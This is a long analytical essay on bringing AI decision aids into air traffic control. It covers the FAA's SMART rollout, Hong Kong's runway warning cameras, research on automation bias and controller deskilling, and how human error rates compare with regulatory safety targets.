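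The American controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), was more guarded when the FAA launched its SMART software in September 2026. SMART suggests changes to flight schedules to reduce congestion, and controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft. NATCA said it had not been involved in designing, testing or introducing the software and so could not comment on its effect on the workforce, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). The complaint about consultation is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about whether software can separate aircraft.

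Controllers know the work better than almost anyone, but they also have jobs and bargaining power to protect. IFATCA lists possible job losses among the main effects of automation. Baumgartner acknowledges that a small group of specialised controllers can, in rare cases, "blackmail the system". But he denies that controllers oppose all change, saying that they deal with changes nearly every week and that new tools have seldom delivered what was promised.

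In the debate about pilots, too, some of the people arguing for human control have both expertise and a stake in the outcome. Jason Ambrosi, president of a union with more than 78,000 members, opposes removing either pilot from airliners (Ambrosi (2024), in *Fully autonomous planes could be coming to a flight near you*). He describes how a FedEx crew avoided a Southwest jet in dense fog over Austin in 2023, and how two pilots landed an Alaska Airlines jet after a door plug blew out in 2024. Both are good examples of crews coping with sudden danger, but they don't show what a machine would have done, and they involve pilots rather than controllers.

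Ambrosi also cites his union's survey, in which nearly 80 per cent of American adults said remotely operated planes would make them feel less safe. The survey measures public trust, not how safe the planes would be. He accuses manufacturers of seeking profit, and the companies selling automation do have an interest too.

Some people outside the unions also want humans to stay in control. Patrick Arnzen, who runs a flight-training company, would never give a computer "the full reins" (Higgins (2025), in *Air traffic control isn't the place for AI, aviation CEO says*). One of his reasons is that AI cannot react quickly enough, although speed is one of computers' main strengths. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, answered "hell no" when CBS News asked about replacing controllers with AI, though he also said that people make mistakes and need better tools.

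Britain's Project Bluebird is developing AI for air traffic control, but even its leader, Richard Cannon, says his team doesn't want to automate control of UK airspace. The Week's *How AI can — and cannot — be used to help air traffic controllers* reports that the project's researchers would not give their system authority to decide where aircraft go.

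## The case for machines that advise and people who decide

Most aviation authorities want software to advise and people to decide. The tools they want would fall between levels 2 and 5 on the National Research Council panel's scale. At level 2 the computer lists the options, and at level 5 it acts only after a person approves. IFATCA and the officials who run air traffic control in the United States and Hong Kong all take this view.

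Advocates of this arrangement point out that people and software tend to make different mistakes. Software won't forget an aircraft, and a controller may notice that a suggested route runs into a storm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one suggestion in 1,000 is dangerous and that controllers reject 99 in 100 of those. Only one suggestion in 100,000 then becomes a dangerous clearance. Because the controller has been working the traffic all along, they can carry on if the tool fails. The air traffic service provider can also record which suggestions controllers reject, to learn the software's weaknesses before giving it any authority.

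The weak point is the assumption that controllers reject 99 in 100 dangerous suggestions. If they reject only half, one in every 2,000 suggestions is dangerous and still gets through, and the person adds very little protection.

### What SMART does

The FAA's SMART software (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) began limited use on 21 September 2026 at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. Boston-based Air Space Intelligence supplies it under a 12-year, $875 million contract. The contract also covers new data systems for the FAA's national command centre, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*.

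SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where congestion will build up. Its suggestions pass through several people, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and send recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them on to individual facilities. Local managers then decide whether to use them.

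This is traffic planning, which works on a much longer timescale than separation. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the FAA wants to plan "hours, days and even weeks ahead". Duffy gave CBS News the example of spotting a problem 45 days out and moving some flights by five, seven or ten minutes. If airlines have scheduled 12 arrivals in a quarter of an hour at an airport that can land nine, moving three into the next quarter-hour removes the queue, provided there is room for them. Controllers still have to keep all 12 apart on the day.

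The FAA currently closes stormy airspace in large rectangular blocks, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely use. ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) reports that SMART is also meant to show planners those gaps more clearly.

A bad recommendation from SMART would therefore be more likely to delay aircraft than to put two on a collision course. But if it sent 18 aircraft into a sector whose controller could handle 15, the controller would be more likely to make a mistake, perhaps hours after a manager had accepted the plan. FedScoop reports that the tool is meant to cut delays, not to improve safety.

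Duffy has described SMART as essentially "dumb AI", according to Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*. At the launch, Duffy said, "It's always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America." Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, told NPR in *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the machine never makes a decision. Buckendorf has a product to sell, but there is a chain of people between SMART and a pilot, which supports his claim.

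Don Beyer, the Democratic congressman whose district includes Reagan National, accused the FAA of using his constituents as "guinea pigs" for a system that "holds Americans' lives in its hands". That overstates what the software controls, but his complaint about preparation is harder to dismiss. Beyer said he had learned that controllers were neither consulted on the design nor trained before the launch, according to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*. The controllers' union has also complained about the lack of consultation.

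Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a conversation with Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries. A week later, Beyer still helped lead a request to pause the tool. In FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, he called for independently verified testing.

### Results since the launch

On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to all 22 en route centres. By then, according to FAA figures in AVweb, the software had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That comes to 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons over 50 days, with three to four flights rerouted a day. One flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes.

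Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) notes that the FAA did not explain how it calculated the savings or what it compared them with. Dispatchers and traffic managers were routing flights around storms long before SMART, so they might have found the shorter route for some of the 180 flights without it.

The FAA also expanded the tool's use before its planned 90-day evaluation would have ended, although Duffy had promised at the launch to "slow roll" it. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote to Bedford on 24 November asking what data justified going nationwide after 50 days. They called the system "largely untested" and cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against staff who raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The FAA declined to comment and said it would reply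 directly to the lawmakers.

On 1 December Bedford told a House subcommittee that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines and had expanded the tool because people in the industry wanted to try it on routes outside the capital region. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that Bedford named no benchmarks when Representative Hank Johnson asked which ones would show that the tool was ready. Bedford instead mentioned an embedded safety officer and the tool's separation from controllers' systems. He also said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find other routes during a storm that forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert, which is a reasonable guess but not a result.

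The nationwide ground stop came three days after the expansion. The FAA and the company both deny any link. According to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, the FAA's reason is that SMART doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Bedford's account of a technician working on a faulty line doesn't involve SMART either.

The most useful missing figure is how often local managers accept SMART's recommendations. Infobae, citing the magazine *Airways*, notes that the FAA did not publish it. Even that figure would be hard to interpret, because a 98 per cent acceptance rate could mean that the recommendations were very good or that managers had stopped checking them. To tell which, the FAA would have to review the recommendations that turned out badly and count how many the managers had rejected. The lawmakers who asked for a pause in October, in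 a letter published by the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026), asked whether the FAA records acceptances and overrides at all.

### Hong Kong's runway warnings

Hong Kong's airport uses AI to warn controllers of much more immediate dangers. The on.cc report *港機場引入數碼停機坪 斥2.5億元以AI實時監察飛機動向* (2023) describes a system with 240 high-resolution cameras, on which the airport and the civil aviation department spent HK$250 million. It labels each aircraft on the controllers' screens, clears fog from the picture and works in darkness. It also warns of objects on the runway and aircraft taking a wrong turn. In a simulation that Whitley and colleagues watched, it tagged a barely visible vehicle moving into the path of a landing jet and flashed a warning to the controller, who still decides whether the jet may land.

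SMART proposes a plan for a person to check, while in Hong Kong the person does the work and the machine checks for danger. A machine might have done the same at LaGuardia. If the cameras miss a vehicle, a controller who is still looking may see it.

That depends on the controller still looking. The airport's head of operations told on.cc that staff would no longer need to watch everything by eye and radar or memorise flight call signs. If the system fails, the plan is for staff to go back to eyesight and radar. He also said the airport wanted to handle more flights without adding people. Staff would therefore have to fall back on a habit they practise less, while the airport is busier.

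Wesley Yung, Hong Kong's chief air traffic control officer, says the technology has made flying safer but gives no figures for accidents or false alarms. Whitley and colleagues also quote a 2025 working paper from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which warns that advanced automation can lead to "over-reliance on systems and lack of attention in emergency situations".

### Bainbridge's argument

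Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied people running industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why over-reliance is so hard to avoid. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but they leave the operator with the parts they could not work out how to automate. The remaining work is therefore harder on average than the old job.

The operator also has to watch the machine and take over if it goes wrong. Bainbridge saw several problems with this. Even motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when the machine fails. An operator also needs a current mental picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before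 a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A controller taking over from failed software would have to form that picture while the aircraft kept moving.

If engineers installed the computer because it weighs more information than a person can, the person has no good way to tell whether any of its decisions is right. They can only judge whether it looks reasonable.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. She also warned that the first generation of automated plants was relying on skills that operators had learned through manual control. The November ground stop illustrates this kind of skill. In *Air traffic controllers' union head on the nationwide ground stop* (2026), union president Nick Daniels told NPR that a controller with an intermittent frequency looks for a colleague whose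 radio can still reach the aircraft. Controllers can do that quickly because they work with the aircraft, the radios and one another every day.

Her argument applies less strongly to a tool that only advises. A Hong Kong controller still clears every landing, and a controller who gets a suggested heading still has to send it. The argument applies more strongly as the controller's role shrinks from choosing a clearance to approving one, and then to watching the software send it.

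### Experiments with controllers and others

For *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested experienced controllers with and without a conflict-detection aid. The controllers worked simulated traffic in which pilots chose many of their own routes, which makes conflicts harder to foresee. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second, the aid missed a conflict, and controllers were more likely to detect that conflict when working without the aid.

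The researchers also recorded where the controllers looked. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often with the aid than when they worked by hand. This is good evidence that the aid changed how they worked, rather than that the conflict was unusually difficult. But the comparison rests on one conflict in a simulator, so we can't use it to estimate how often controllers would miss conflicts in real control rooms.

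Let *h* be the share of conflicts that a controller misses when working alone, *a* the share that such an aid misses, and *p* the share of the aid's misses that the controller also misses. If the controller acts on every correct alert, the two together miss *a* × *p* of all conflicts. The aid helps only if *a* × *p* is less than *h*, and does more harm than good if it is greater.

Suppose a controller working alone misses 1 per cent of conflicts and the aid misses 5 per cent. If the controller watches as carefully as before, the pair will miss 0.05 per cent. If the controller relies on the aid and misses half of the conflicts it misses, the pair will miss 2.5 per cent, which is worse than the controller alone. Metzger and Parasuraman's result suggests that controllers are more likely to miss a conflict when the aid has missed it than when they work alone, but doesn't show how much more likely.

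Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students rather than controllers on a simulated flying task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some students had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When it failed to prompt them, they responded correctly to 59 per cent of events. Students without the computer responded correctly to 97 per cent, using the same instruments. At those rates, the computer would have to miss fewer than about 7 in 100 events (3 ÷ 41) for a student using it to do better than a student alone, assuming students respond correctly to every prompt.

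Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the problem. The lawmakers' October letter cites a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), which found over-reliance among both novices and experts. It was worst when several tasks competed for people's attention, and neither simple practice nor instructions eliminated it. The controllers at Reagan National and LaGuardia were each covering two jobs when the accidents happened.

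Controllers can also err the other way and reject good advice. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst tested this in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (2014). They recorded how 16 controllers solved simulated conflicts, then showed each controller their own solutions as if a computer had suggested them. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than a colleague's different ones, but still rejected about a quarter of their own.

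The European MAHALO project followed up that work with machine learning. Its researchers trained models on controllers' past decisions, then gave controllers in Italy and Sweden three kinds of advice in a simulator: advice modelled on the individual, advice modelled on the group, and the solution a program calculated as best. They also varied how fully they explained each suggestion on the display. Controllers differed in what they preferred, and neither personal matching nor fuller explanation made advice more acceptable to everyone.

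Both studies were mainly about acceptance, but a provider needs to know whether controllers accept the good suggestions and reject the dangerous ones. A display that persuaded controllers to accept every suggestion would score very well on acceptance while removing the protection they are there to provide.

### Loss of skill

The best-known recent evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight suspicious growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and in the three months after.

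Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4 per cent. The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Other explanations are possible, because nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random. In the second period the doctors also examined 734 patients with AI, which brought the total to 1,382, or 74 per cent more than in the first, so they may have been more rushed. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, below the original rate without it. If lost skill were the only cause, the software should have made up for more of the loss. A change in the patients or the workload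 probably explains part of the fall.

The study is a warning about how soon skill might fade, but it doesn't measure how much skill controllers would lose. Controllers haven't yet worked with automated separation long enough for a similar comparison. A provider that introduced the software could make that comparison cheaply by testing the same controllers without it in a simulator, before the change and every few months afterward.

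### How long a supervisor has

Suppose software sends clearances itself while a supervisor watches 12 aircraft. One aircraft is cruising at flight level 350, and another is climbing through flight level 320. The software should stop the climb at 340, which is 1,000 feet below the first aircraft, but it mistakenly clears the climbing aircraft to 370. The two will be within 5 miles of each other horizontally, so they will lose separation as soon as the climbing aircraft passes 340.

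The supervisor has to get the aircraft to level off before then. The table assumes that the instruction and readback take 8 seconds, that the pilot takes another 7 to begin levelling off, and that the aircraft levels off gently, at about a twentieth of the acceleration due to gravity.

| | Climbing at 1,500 feet a minute | Climbing at 3,000 feet a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach level 340 at a steady climb | 80 seconds | 40 seconds |
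| Instruction and readback | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Pilot's response | 7 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Allowance for levelling off | 8 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Left to notice and understand | 57 seconds | 9 seconds |

If the supervisor looks at each aircraft for 5 seconds in turn, checking all 12 takes a minute. If understanding the mistake and choosing a correction takes another 15 seconds, the supervisor has 42 seconds to notice the aircraft in the slower climb. That will happen in 70 per cent of cases if the mistake comes at a random point in the scan. In the faster climb, there isn't time to correct the mistake even if the supervisor is looking at the right aircraft from the start.

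These assumptions are generous in one respect, which is that the supervisor spots the mistake at the first look. Average detection times in Crutchfield's study of tower controllers ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. The supervisor would succeed in the slower climb if detection took 14 seconds. If it took 204, the aircraft would have passed level 340 two minutes before the supervisor noticed the mistake.

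A conflict alert would help if it didn't have the same fault as the software. The aircraft's own collision-avoidance equipment might also prevent a collision after separation was lost. But a late correction from the ground can contradict that equipment's instructions, as it did before the Überlingen collision of 2002.

A supervisor can stop mistakes much more easily if the software has to wait for approval, since a bad clearance has no effect until someone accepts it. But the supervisor may have a lot to check. If the software proposes three clearances a minute and each takes 15 seconds to check properly, the supervisor will spend 45 seconds of every minute checking. A supervisor who has found no mistake in the last thousand clearances will be tempted to check less carefully. Rules that only require a human to approve each decision don't address these problems.

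### Designs that keep people engaged

One remedy is to give the work back to people from time to time. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Volunteers in a flight simulation flew and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to notice when it failed. They did this badly for the first 40 minutes, after which some of them monitored the engines themselves for 10 minutes before the automation resumed. This group then detected significantly more of the system's failures than the volunteers whose automation had run throughout.

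A control centre could do something similar by having controllers separate traffic themselves for part of each shift. That would address Bainbridge's worry about practice as well as the problem of attention. As with human backup, the centre would give up some of the software's extra capacity. Simulator sessions would reduce capacity less and could include rare failures that a controller might never meet on shift, but they would do less to keep attention on the live display.

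A second approach makes people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several versions online with 199 people, who made decisions about the ingredients of meals. In one version, participants made their own choice before the AI's suggestion appeared. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simply showing an explanation did, but people liked the most effective designs least. Choosing ingredients is very different from controlling air traffic, and a controller with two aircraft converging can't always work out a complete answer before looking at the computer's. The approach would be easier to use for SMART, whose managers often have hours to decide.

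A third option is for the controller to make the decisions and for software to check them, as in Hong Kong. The controller keeps practising the whole job, and the software can block or flag the few choices that would break a firm rule, such as clearing a truck onto a runway in front of a landing jet. Maastricht's conflict display already does something similar for headings and speeds.

This arrangement fits the experimental evidence best, since controllers pay less attention when the machine does the work. It loses most of the staff savings, and controllers may still come to rely on the warning. False alarms must also be rare, or controllers will get used to the warning, as they may have done at Reagan National.

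## How safe human controllers are and how safe a replacement must be

The case for each arrangement depends on how often controllers fail now. Official statistics cover losses of separation, runway incursions and accidents, but each measure has a different denominator and different gaps.

### Losses of separation

Blajev (2025), in *NM Top 5 Safety Priorities*, analysed the most serious European incidents of 2024 for EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental air traffic organisation. The sample came from 33 air traffic providers and included 97 losses of separation en route and 147 near airports. A rate per flight hour takes five steps:

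1. The two groups make 244 serious losses of separation.
2. EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview 2025* (2026) gives 11.1 million flights for 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before, so there were about 10.7 million in 2024.
3. Dividing 244 by 10.7 million gives about 23 per million flights.
4. If the average flight spends an hour and a half in this airspace, 10.7 million flights make about 16 million flight hours.
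5. Dividing 244 by 16 million gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, or one serious loss of separation about every 66,000 flight hours.

The true rate is probably higher, because the flight count covers the whole network while the incident count covers only the providers that took part. The hour and a half is an assumption, and using two hours instead would give 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Controllers started more than half of these events. In 50 of the en route cases, a controller cleared one aircraft without noticing another close by, usually while moving it to the level at which it had to leave the sector or granting a pilot's request to climb or descend. Near airports, 80 cases began with poor planning or sequencing of arrivals and departures. Together, these mistakes account for 130 events, or about 8 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. Software that checked each clearance against nearby traffic before the controller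 sent it ought to catch many of the 50 en route cases.

Blajev also recorded what stopped each incident from getting worse:

| What stopped it | En route | Near airports |
|---|---|---|
| Early prevention of the conflict | 4 | 6 |
| Controllers' late action, or no need for it | 31 | 100 |
| Onboard collision-avoidance equipment, or no need for it | 44 | 27 |
| Pilots seeing the other aircraft, or no need to | 0 | 3 |
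| Luck | 18 | 11 |

The last row looks worse than it is, because 17 of the 18 en route cases were aircraft entering restricted airspace and 9 of the 11 cases near airports were encounters with drones. The remaining en route case involved an aircraft without a working transponder, and it got past every defence. A fault like this, which affects all the defences at once, would defeat a machine too.

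NAV CANADA's *Annual Report* gives a lower rate for fiscal 2025, 0.7 separation incidents per 100,000 movements, or 7 per million. The two figures can't show whose controllers are safer, because a movement isn't the same as a flight and the two organisations may not count the same incidents.

### Runway incursions

The FAA defines a runway incursion as the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area of a runway (Healey, Debban and colleagues, 2026, *Runway Incursion Mitigation Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Summary Report*). The trade publication AIN (2026) puts the US total at close to 1,700 a year between 2019 and 2025, apart from a dip during the pandemic.

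Controllers cause a minority of runway incursions. Ryan's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* attributes nearly 62 per cent of the 1,758 incursions in fiscal 2024 to pilots' mistakes. Maui Now's analysis of FAA data attributes 18 per cent to controllers, which would be about 316 incursions if applied to the 2024 total.

Few incursions come close to a collision. The FAA put nine in its two most serious categories in fiscal 2024, and the 44 per cent rise in Ryan's headline implies about 13 in 2025. If American towers handled about 55 million takeoffs and landings in each year, the rate rose from 0.16 to 0.24 per million. The rise may be due to chance. If the underlying danger had stayed the same, 13 or more of the 22 serious incursions would fall in the second year about a quarter of the time. Chance probably also explains part of the earlier fall that Flight Safety Foundation (2018)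 reported, from 19 serious incursions in fiscal 2016 to 8 in 2017.

### Accidents

For 2020 to 2023, the Performance Review Commission's *Performance Review Report* (2025) lists no accidents that air traffic management contributed to, directly or indirectly, among aircraft over 2,250 kilograms in the EUROCONTROL area. About 30 million flights took place in that period, even with the pandemic. But in 2001 and 2002, Europe had two collisions within nine months, one on the runway at Milan's Linate airport and one in the air over Überlingen, which together killed 189 people.

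The American rate of fatal airliner collisions depends heavily on when the count starts. The FAA handles more than 45,000 flights a day, according to its NAS Safety Review Team, or about 16 million a year. Between January 2025 and March 2026, airliners were in two fatal collisions, at Reagan National and LaGuardia, which is about one per 10 million flights. No airliner collision killed anyone in the United States in the ten years before that, so starting the count in January 2015 gives about one per 90 million.

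AIN's *FSF Warns Rising Mixed Use Airspace Risk* (2026) counts four events related to midair collisions worldwide in 2025, compared with three in the previous five years combined. IATA counted 38.7 million airline flights in 2025, so there was about one such event per 10 million flights. Only the event at Reagan National was fatal.

Most aircraft accidents have little to do with keeping aircraft apart, so even a perfect controller, human or machine, would not prevent most of them. ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, recorded 25 accidents to scheduled commercial flights in its European region in 2025, or 2.70 per million departures. According to IATA, the most common kinds worldwide were tail strikes, landing gear trouble, runway excursions and ground damage.

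### Why the baseline is hard to measure

American runways appear to have become more dangerous if all incursions are counted, but safer if only serious ones are. The FAA's *Runway Safety Report 2009* (2009) records 1,009 incursions in fiscal 2008, 25 of them serious, in more than 58 million operations. By fiscal 2024 the total had risen by 74 per cent, while serious incursions had fallen by 64 per cent.

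Better reporting of minor events could explain much of this. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2014), the transport department's auditor, warned that the FAA had changed its reporting process and was receiving more reports, so it would need several years to establish a new baseline before it could tell whether its safety measures worked. AIN's *FAA Progressing on Runway Safety Recommendations* (2025) describes a later audit that found weaknesses in how the FAA shared and analysed its data.

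Automatic detection can change the count even more abruptly. The Performance Review Commission has begun looking for dangerous events in recorded flight paths, as well as in reports from each country. Suppose 1,000 losses of separation happen every year, people report 400 of them and a new detection program finds 950. The official number would more than double even though the actual number stayed the same. If a provider introduced automated control and the detection program in the same year, automated control would look much worse than the controllers it replaced. To make a fair comparison, the provider would have to run the same program on old recordings.

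Reports can also lack the details that matter most. Blajev's en route sample includes the controller's workload for only 25 of 97 cases. Workload was high in 16 of those, which supports the argument that controllers are overworked, but too low in four.

Statistics on serious incidents leave out nearly all the errors that somebody caught in time. If a pilot questions a wrong flight level during the readback and the controller corrects it, there may be nothing to report. The statistics also leave out most of the dangers that controllers remove, such as a pilot's misunderstanding or a developing emergency.

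This second omission could change whether controllers or software look safer. Suppose controllers cause *c* accidents in some period and prevent *s* that others would have caused. Software that causes half as many accidents itself but prevents only 90 per cent of the others changes the total by 0.1*s* − 0.5*c*, so it makes flying more dangerous if *s* is more than five times *c*. Official data give a rough idea of *c* but almost no idea of *s*. Pritchett's argument for keeping people in control amounts to a claim that *s* is large.

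### Estimating human error task by task

Engineers who can't count errors directly sometimes use human reliability analysis, a method from the nuclear industry. The analyst breaks a job into tasks, estimates the chance of an error in each, and works out which combinations of errors and equipment failures would cause an accident. If an accident requires two independent failures, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either failure alone would cause an accident and both are rare, the analyst adds their probabilities to get an approximate total.

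HEART, a method that Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s, is one way to estimate the probability of human error. The analyst picks the type of task from a list and takes its basic error probability. For each adverse condition, the analyst takes a multiplier *M* from a second list and judges what share *a* of the full effect applies, from 0 to 1. The analyst then multiplies the basic probability by (*M* − 1) × *a* + 1 for each condition.

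A routine, rapid and highly practised task has a basic error probability of 0.02, with a range from 0.007 to 0.045. A shortage of time to detect and correct errors can multiply that probability by up to 11. An analyst who thinks a fifth of that effect applies multiplies by 3 and gets 0.06, while one who thinks half applies multiplies by 6 and gets 0.12. Including the range of the basic figure, the answer could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.27. Barry Kirwan and Huw Gibson adapted the method to controllers' tasks in *CARA* (2007), but analysts still have to make these judgements.

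When Kirwan and colleagues tested HEART and two similar methods in the 1990s, 30 assessors estimated error probabilities for tasks whose true rates the researchers knew. About 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate, which for a rate of one in 1,000 means anywhere from one in 100 to one in 10,000. That may be accurate enough to find the weak points in a procedure, but not to show that a machine is twice as safe as a person.

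Combining the estimates adds another uncertainty, because people influence one another. The National Research Council's panel gave the example of a trainee who notices a senior controller's mistake but is reluctant to question it. Suppose each would miss a given conflict one time in 100. If they work independently, both miss it one time in 10,000. THERP, an older method, assumes that under high dependence, if the first person misses the conflict, the second person's chance of missing it rises from *p* to (1 + *p*)/2, or 0.505 in this case. Both then miss it about once in 200, about fifty times as often.

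The panel thought that getting even partly reliable human error rates for air traffic control would take massive data collection. It thought the method was more useful when the absolute numbers weren't relied on. In a 1981 nuclear study, Hall and colleagues started with assumed human error rates, then reran the calculation with those rates multiplied by different amounts. This showed where human error made a big difference to safety and where it hardly mattered. An air traffic provider could do the same before deciding which of a controller's tasks to automate.

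### Numerical targets already in use

Regulators set a target level of safety, the highest accident rate they will accept in designing an air traffic system. Two figures are often cited, and both are genuine, but they measure different things.

For en route systems introduced after 2000, ICAO's safety target is 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour for each dimension of separation (sideways, along the track and vertical). Planners use this target to set separation minimums. In each dimension, it covers only collisions that follow a loss of planned separation in that dimension. By convention, one collision counts as two accidents because it destroys two aircraft.

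EUROCONTROL's figure, from its 2001 safety requirement ESARR 4, is 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour. It covers all commercial aircraft accidents to which air traffic management directly contributes, including those on runways. The figure is close to three times ICAO's, which would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, but this appears to be a coincidence, since EUROCONTROL based its figure on Europe's accident history.

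At 2025 traffic levels and an average of an hour and a half per flight, Europe has about 16.7 million flight hours a year. EUROCONTROL's ceiling would allow 0.26 accidents a year, or about one every four years. ICAO's would allow one collision every 24 years in each dimension.

Europe's four years without such an accident don't prove that its controllers meet the ceiling. Thirty million flights make about 45 million flight hours, in which a system exactly at the ceiling would average 0.7 accidents and have none about half the time. Even a system four times worse would have a 6 per cent chance of none. Developers of an automated system would have the same difficulty proving that it met the ceiling, with far less operating experience.

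The FAA's *Runway Safety Report 2011* also sets a target for runways, a limit of 0.395 serious incursions per million operations. The 2008 rate of 0.43 would have exceeded it, and the estimates for 2024 and 2025 are well below it.

A target in a specification is weak evidence of performance in service. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) mentions a new voice communications system for controllers in which one outage lasted as long as the total downtime its specification allowed over hundreds of years. The target of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ also covers the whole air traffic system. The allowed risk has to be divided among radar, radio, procedures, people and any software that chooses clearances, so the software alone would have to be safer than that target.

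### Which controller should a machine have to beat?

The most lenient standard requires software to be at least as safe as the average controller. Jonathan Hammond's argument against NATS, that software can improve on people without being perfect, supports this standard. One weakness is that software could do better than controllers on thousands of ordinary days but much worse in emergencies, and its average would look fine until enough emergencies had happened.

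A stricter standard is a rested expert with the best tools available today. Supporters argue that the choice isn't just between a machine and the present system, because the present system can also improve. Healey and colleagues report that 98 trouble spots at American airports had, on average, 77 per cent fewer incursions a year after changes to taxiways and other measures. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, since the FAA picked places with unusually high counts. The collision-avoidance equipment that the NTSB simulated after the Reagan National collision would also improve the system without replacing anyone.

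Advocates of automation can answer that short-staffed centres often have no rested expert available. Comparing automation with a tired controller may be fair for a single shift, but it is a poor comparison for a system that will run for 20 years, because the same money and time could train more controllers.

Some people want a machine to be many times safer than any controller, and the best reason is that estimates of its safety may be wrong. Suppose engineers estimate that software has half the controllers' accident rate, but the estimate is too low by a factor of ten. The real rate would then be five times the controllers' rate. If they had estimated a tenth, the same error would leave the software no worse than the controllers. Another reason is that a software fault can affect every control centre at once.

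Growth in traffic is another reason to require a replacement to be safer than human controllers are today. The Performance Review Commission expects 15.4 million flights a year in Europe by 2050, 52 per cent more than in 2023, so the accident rate per flight would have to fall by about a third to keep the number of accidents the same. The same reasoning applies to human controllers, so it doesn't justify a stricter standard for machines alone.

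The best starting point for a permanent system's safety standard is the performance of a rested expert controller, plus a margin that shrinks as the evidence becomes more certain. Requiring software to be "many times safer" regardless of the quality of the evidence would exclude good software as well as bad.

### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report on self-driving cars, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made the best-known argument against waiting for near-perfection. They compared allowing the cars on the road once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Across hundreds of scenarios, allowing them earlier nearly always saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

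The same logic applies to air traffic control, but the numbers are far smaller. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so even a small improvement saves many lives. If European air traffic management caused accidents at EUROCONTROL's ceiling, software that halved the rate would prevent 0.13 accidents a year. A ten-year delay would therefore lead to 1.3 more accidents. If a provider instead installed the software early, and it proved four times as dangerous as the controllers but nobody realised for three years, it would cause 2.3 extra accidents.

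Those cases are invented, and a provider would try to notice a problem sooner. They show that delay does much less harm in a job that people already do very safely, while a bad launch can still be disastrous. Kalra and Groves also assumed that cars would improve faster once they were on the road. Air traffic software can gain some of that experience in shadow operation, where it processes live traffic but nobody acts on its decisions, so it can learn without putting passengers at risk.

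### How people judge a machine's mistakes

Most of the evidence on public attitudes comes from other uses of machines. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

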